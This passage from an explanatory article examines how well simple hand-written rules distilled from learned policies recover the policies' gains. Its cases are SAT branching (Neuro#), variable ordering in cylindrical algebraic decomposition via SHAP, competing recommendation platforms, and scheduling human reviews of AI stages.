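The paper plots this comparison without printing averages, so the time-only policy's exact share is not available. It prints figures only for the full policy, which needed 1,320 decisions, and for SharpSAT, which needed 93,093 with the 100,000 limit and 809,408 without it.

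When the baseline and the full policy are so far apart, a rule can recover most of the gain and still be much worse than the policy. Suppose the time-only policy needed 10,000 decisions. It would recover 91% of the gain with the limit and 99% without it, but would still need more than seven times as many decisions as the full policy. Comparing reduction factors is more informative for gains this large. In the example with the limit, the time-only policy would reduce the number of decisions 9-fold, compared with 71-fold for the full policy.

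Even such a rule could be the better choice in practice. On one set of automaton problems, SharpSAT made 331 decisions per second and Neuro# only 17, because Neuro# has to run its network for each decision. A rule that looks up one number per variable should run at close to SharpSAT's speed, so it could make about 19 times as many decisions as the policy in the same time.

The time-only policy is already close to a written rule. It scores a variable only by its time step, so all variables from the same step tie. On a 12-move problem, the policy therefore amounts to a ranking of about a dozen time steps, plus a way of breaking ties. Feeding each time step to the network would reveal the ranking, but Vaezipoor and colleagues don't report it or run a hand-written version, such as "branch on the earliest time step first".

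As with the lead-only policy in Buchberger's algorithm, the result doesn't show that the full policy relies on the same information. Adding information can even make a policy worse. When Vaezipoor and colleagues gave the network SharpSAT's variable scores, it performed worse on both problem families they tested.

### Ordering the variables in a geometric algorithm

Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, or CAD, divides the space of all real values of the variables into cells, within which each given polynomial is always positive, always negative or always zero. Programs use CAD to decide statements about polynomial equations and inequalities. The algorithm needs an ordering of the variables. Any ordering gives a correct result, but the amount of work can differ greatly. For the single polynomial x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 5x³ − 5x² − 6x − 2y, one ordering produces 57 cells and the other produces 3.

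Prompted by the 2020 interpretation of the pair-selection policy, Pickering, Del Rio Almajano and colleagues (2023) asked in *Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation* whether software could automate such analysis. They studied four supervised models instead of a reinforcement-learning policy: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method, a support vector machine and a small neural network. Each model predicted the fastest ordering of three variables from 81 numbers describing a system of polynomials. Supervised learning works here because three variables have only six orderings, so a program can time all six and label the fastest.

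To find out which numbers mattered, they used SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP estimates how much an input contributes to a model's output by comparing outputs with and without it, across many combinations of the other inputs. Pickering and colleagues turned these contributions into rules in four steps:

1. For each model, add up the sizes of each input's contributions over 100 test problems.
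2. Merge inputs that would lead to the same rule, such as the same quantity computed for different variables. This leaves 18 features.
3. Combine the four models' rankings by a vote in which a first place earns 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3, and so on.
4. Turn each of the top six features into a rule that eliminates the variable with the lowest value first, recomputes the feature on the polynomials that remain, and repeats.

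The top feature is the sum of a variable's degrees in all the polynomials. For x₁x₂x₃ − 1 and x₁² − x₂²x₃, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3 for x₁, 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂ and 1 + 1 = 2 for x₃, so the rule eliminates x₃ first because its sum is smallest. This leaves the polynomials x₁³ − x₂, x₁ and x₂. The sums are now 4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so the rule eliminates x₂ next.

Pickering and colleagues ran each rule alone on 1,019 problems in three variables, most of them from real applications. They counted any ordering that didn't finish within 60 seconds as taking 120 seconds.

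| Feature that the rule minimises | Votes | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the variable's degrees in the polynomials | 3.33 | 7,192 |
| Average over polynomials of its average degree in their terms | 2.17 | 7,139 |
| Sum of its degrees in all terms | 1.16 | 7,525 |
| Average over polynomials of the share of terms containing it | 1.15 | 8,683 |
| Number of polynomials containing it | 0.79 | 10,837 |
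| Sum over polynomials of the highest degree of a term containing it | 0.79 | 8,772 |

The top feature gives the same rule as gmods, the best existing one, which del Río and England had derived by analysing CAD's worst case. The vote therefore reproduced gmods without that analysis. No earlier rule had used the second feature. The rule based on it was slightly faster than gmods in total, although it picked the fastest ordering a little less often (54.4% of the time, compared with 56.3%).

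The votes are only a rough guide to performance. The third and fourth features received almost the same number of votes, yet their rules differ by more than 1,100 seconds. SHAP measures how strongly a feature affects a model's prediction, so, like an agreement rate, it doesn't measure the time saved.

Pickering and colleagues then tried all 120 ordered combinations of three of the six features, using the second and third to break ties. The fastest combination took 6,896 seconds, 4% less than gmods and 12% less than Brown's rule, a widely used rule from 2004. Always choosing the fastest ordering would have taken 4,823 seconds.

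They don't report how long the four models' choices took on these 1,019 problems, so the exact share of their gains that the new rule recovers is unknown. But no model can do better than always choosing the fastest ordering, and the new rule closes 12.5% of the gap between gmods and that ideal. The rule therefore recovers at least 12.5% of the gain of any model that beats gmods. With Brown's rule as the baseline, the minimum is 31%.

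Picking the best of 120 rules on the same problems used to compare them favours the winner. This matters less here because the winner uses the top three features in order of votes, so it would have been the natural first choice. The tie-break is a bigger uncertainty. Gmods resorts to a random choice on 25% of the problems, and the new rule on only 5%. Some of the 4% gain may come from having any sensible tie-break, and Pickering and colleagues don't test gmods with a tie-break taken from Brown's rule.

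Researchers could repeat the test with a reinforcement-learning policy. *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2024) cites work by Jia and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to suggest the variable ordering.

### Competing recommendation platforms

The highest share reported for a rule based on a reinforcement-learning policy comes from outside symbolic computation. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a study by Cao, Chen and Heydari of a simulated market in which two platforms compete for customers. One platform learns how strongly to direct its recommendations at different groups of customers, while the other follows a fixed policy. Each round of recommendations changes the market shares, which affect how customers respond in the next round.

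The learned policy behaved differently depending on whether its platform started behind or ahead. The researchers used this difference to improve an existing rule. In the new version, a platform that starts behind commits to a mix of strategies that favours exploration, and one that starts ahead follows a procedure based on market rankings.

The rule and the policy ran on the same test cases. Against an opponent with fixed recommendations, the rule led by an average of 23.2 percentage points in market share and the policy by 28.5, so the rule kept 81.5% of the policy's lead. The rule also handled noisy measurements of market share better than the policy did. Decision trees fitted directly to the policy's actions performed poorly when they ran alone.

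The 81.5% measures the lead from zero, where the two platforms are level, while TrueDegree's 31% is measured from an existing rule, Degree, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A comparable figure would start from the lead of the existing rule before the researchers improved it, which Heydari doesn't give. If that lead had been 15 points, the new rule would recover 61% of the remaining gain, and if it had been 20, the new rule would recover 38%.

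Heydari also gives an example in which a rule recovers almost the whole gain. Each job in this model has three stages, each with an AI system and a human specialist. In each of 30 periods, the organisation can have a specialist review one stage of one job. A review may correct an error and improve both the specialist's skill and the AI's accuracy. Skill and accuracy each have only three levels, so a program can compute the best decision in every situation exactly by working backwards from the last period.

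This optimal policy completes 29.151 jobs, after discounting later periods and subtracting the cost of reviews, compared with 26.621 for the best schedule fixed in advance. Heydari inspected the optimal policy and found a short rule: review the stage with the least accurate AI, break ties in favour of the more skilled specialist, and stop when every AI has reached its highest level. A further condition allows a review in the final period only if it is immediately worthwhile. Used alone, the rule recovers 99.998% of the gain over the fixed schedule.

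The baseline again explains part of this success, because a fixed schedule cannot adjust to which specialists and AI systems have improved. The nearest equivalent in Buchberger's algorithm is First, which picks pairs by age alone. A manager might well think of reviewing the weakest AI first without computing an optimal policy, and an organisation that already did so would probably gain little from one.

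### Why some rules recover more than others

| Problem | How the researchers found the rule | Did it run alone? | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata | Heat maps of the policy's choices | No | Unknown |
| Grid worlds | Retraining with only the time step | Only as a trained network | "Most", without a figure |
| Variable ordering in CAD | SHAP on four supervised models | Yes | At least 12.5%, from gmods |
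| Competing platforms | Analysis of the policy's behaviour | Yes | 81.5%, from a level market |
| Scheduling reviews | Inspection of an exact optimal policy | Yes | 99.998%, from a fixed schedule |

In the grid worlds and the review model, one quantity that the baseline doesn't use accounts for most of the gain. SharpSAT has no access to the time step in the grid worlds, and a fixed schedule in the review model ignores how accurate each AI has become. In CAD, gmods was already based on the most important feature, and the new rule improved on it by only 4%. Pair selection is more like CAD because Degree already uses an informative number. The success of the lead-only policy also suggests that identifying a missing input would not be enough to explain the gain.

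The inputs also need to mean something to a person, as time steps, degrees and accuracy levels do. The distillation for monomial orderings used the numbered exponents in their formulas, which have no such meaning, and it produced no reliable rule.

The number of decisions seems to matter less. Errors have little room to build up in CAD, where a rule makes only two choices for a problem in three variables, but the formulas for monomial orderings failed with only one choice per run. In the larger grid worlds, one number per variable was enough for most of the improvement, although even the full policy makes over a thousand decisions. Having few options to choose from mainly makes a rule easier to judge. With six orderings, researchers can try them all and measure how far a rule is from the best possible result, which nobody can do for pair selection.
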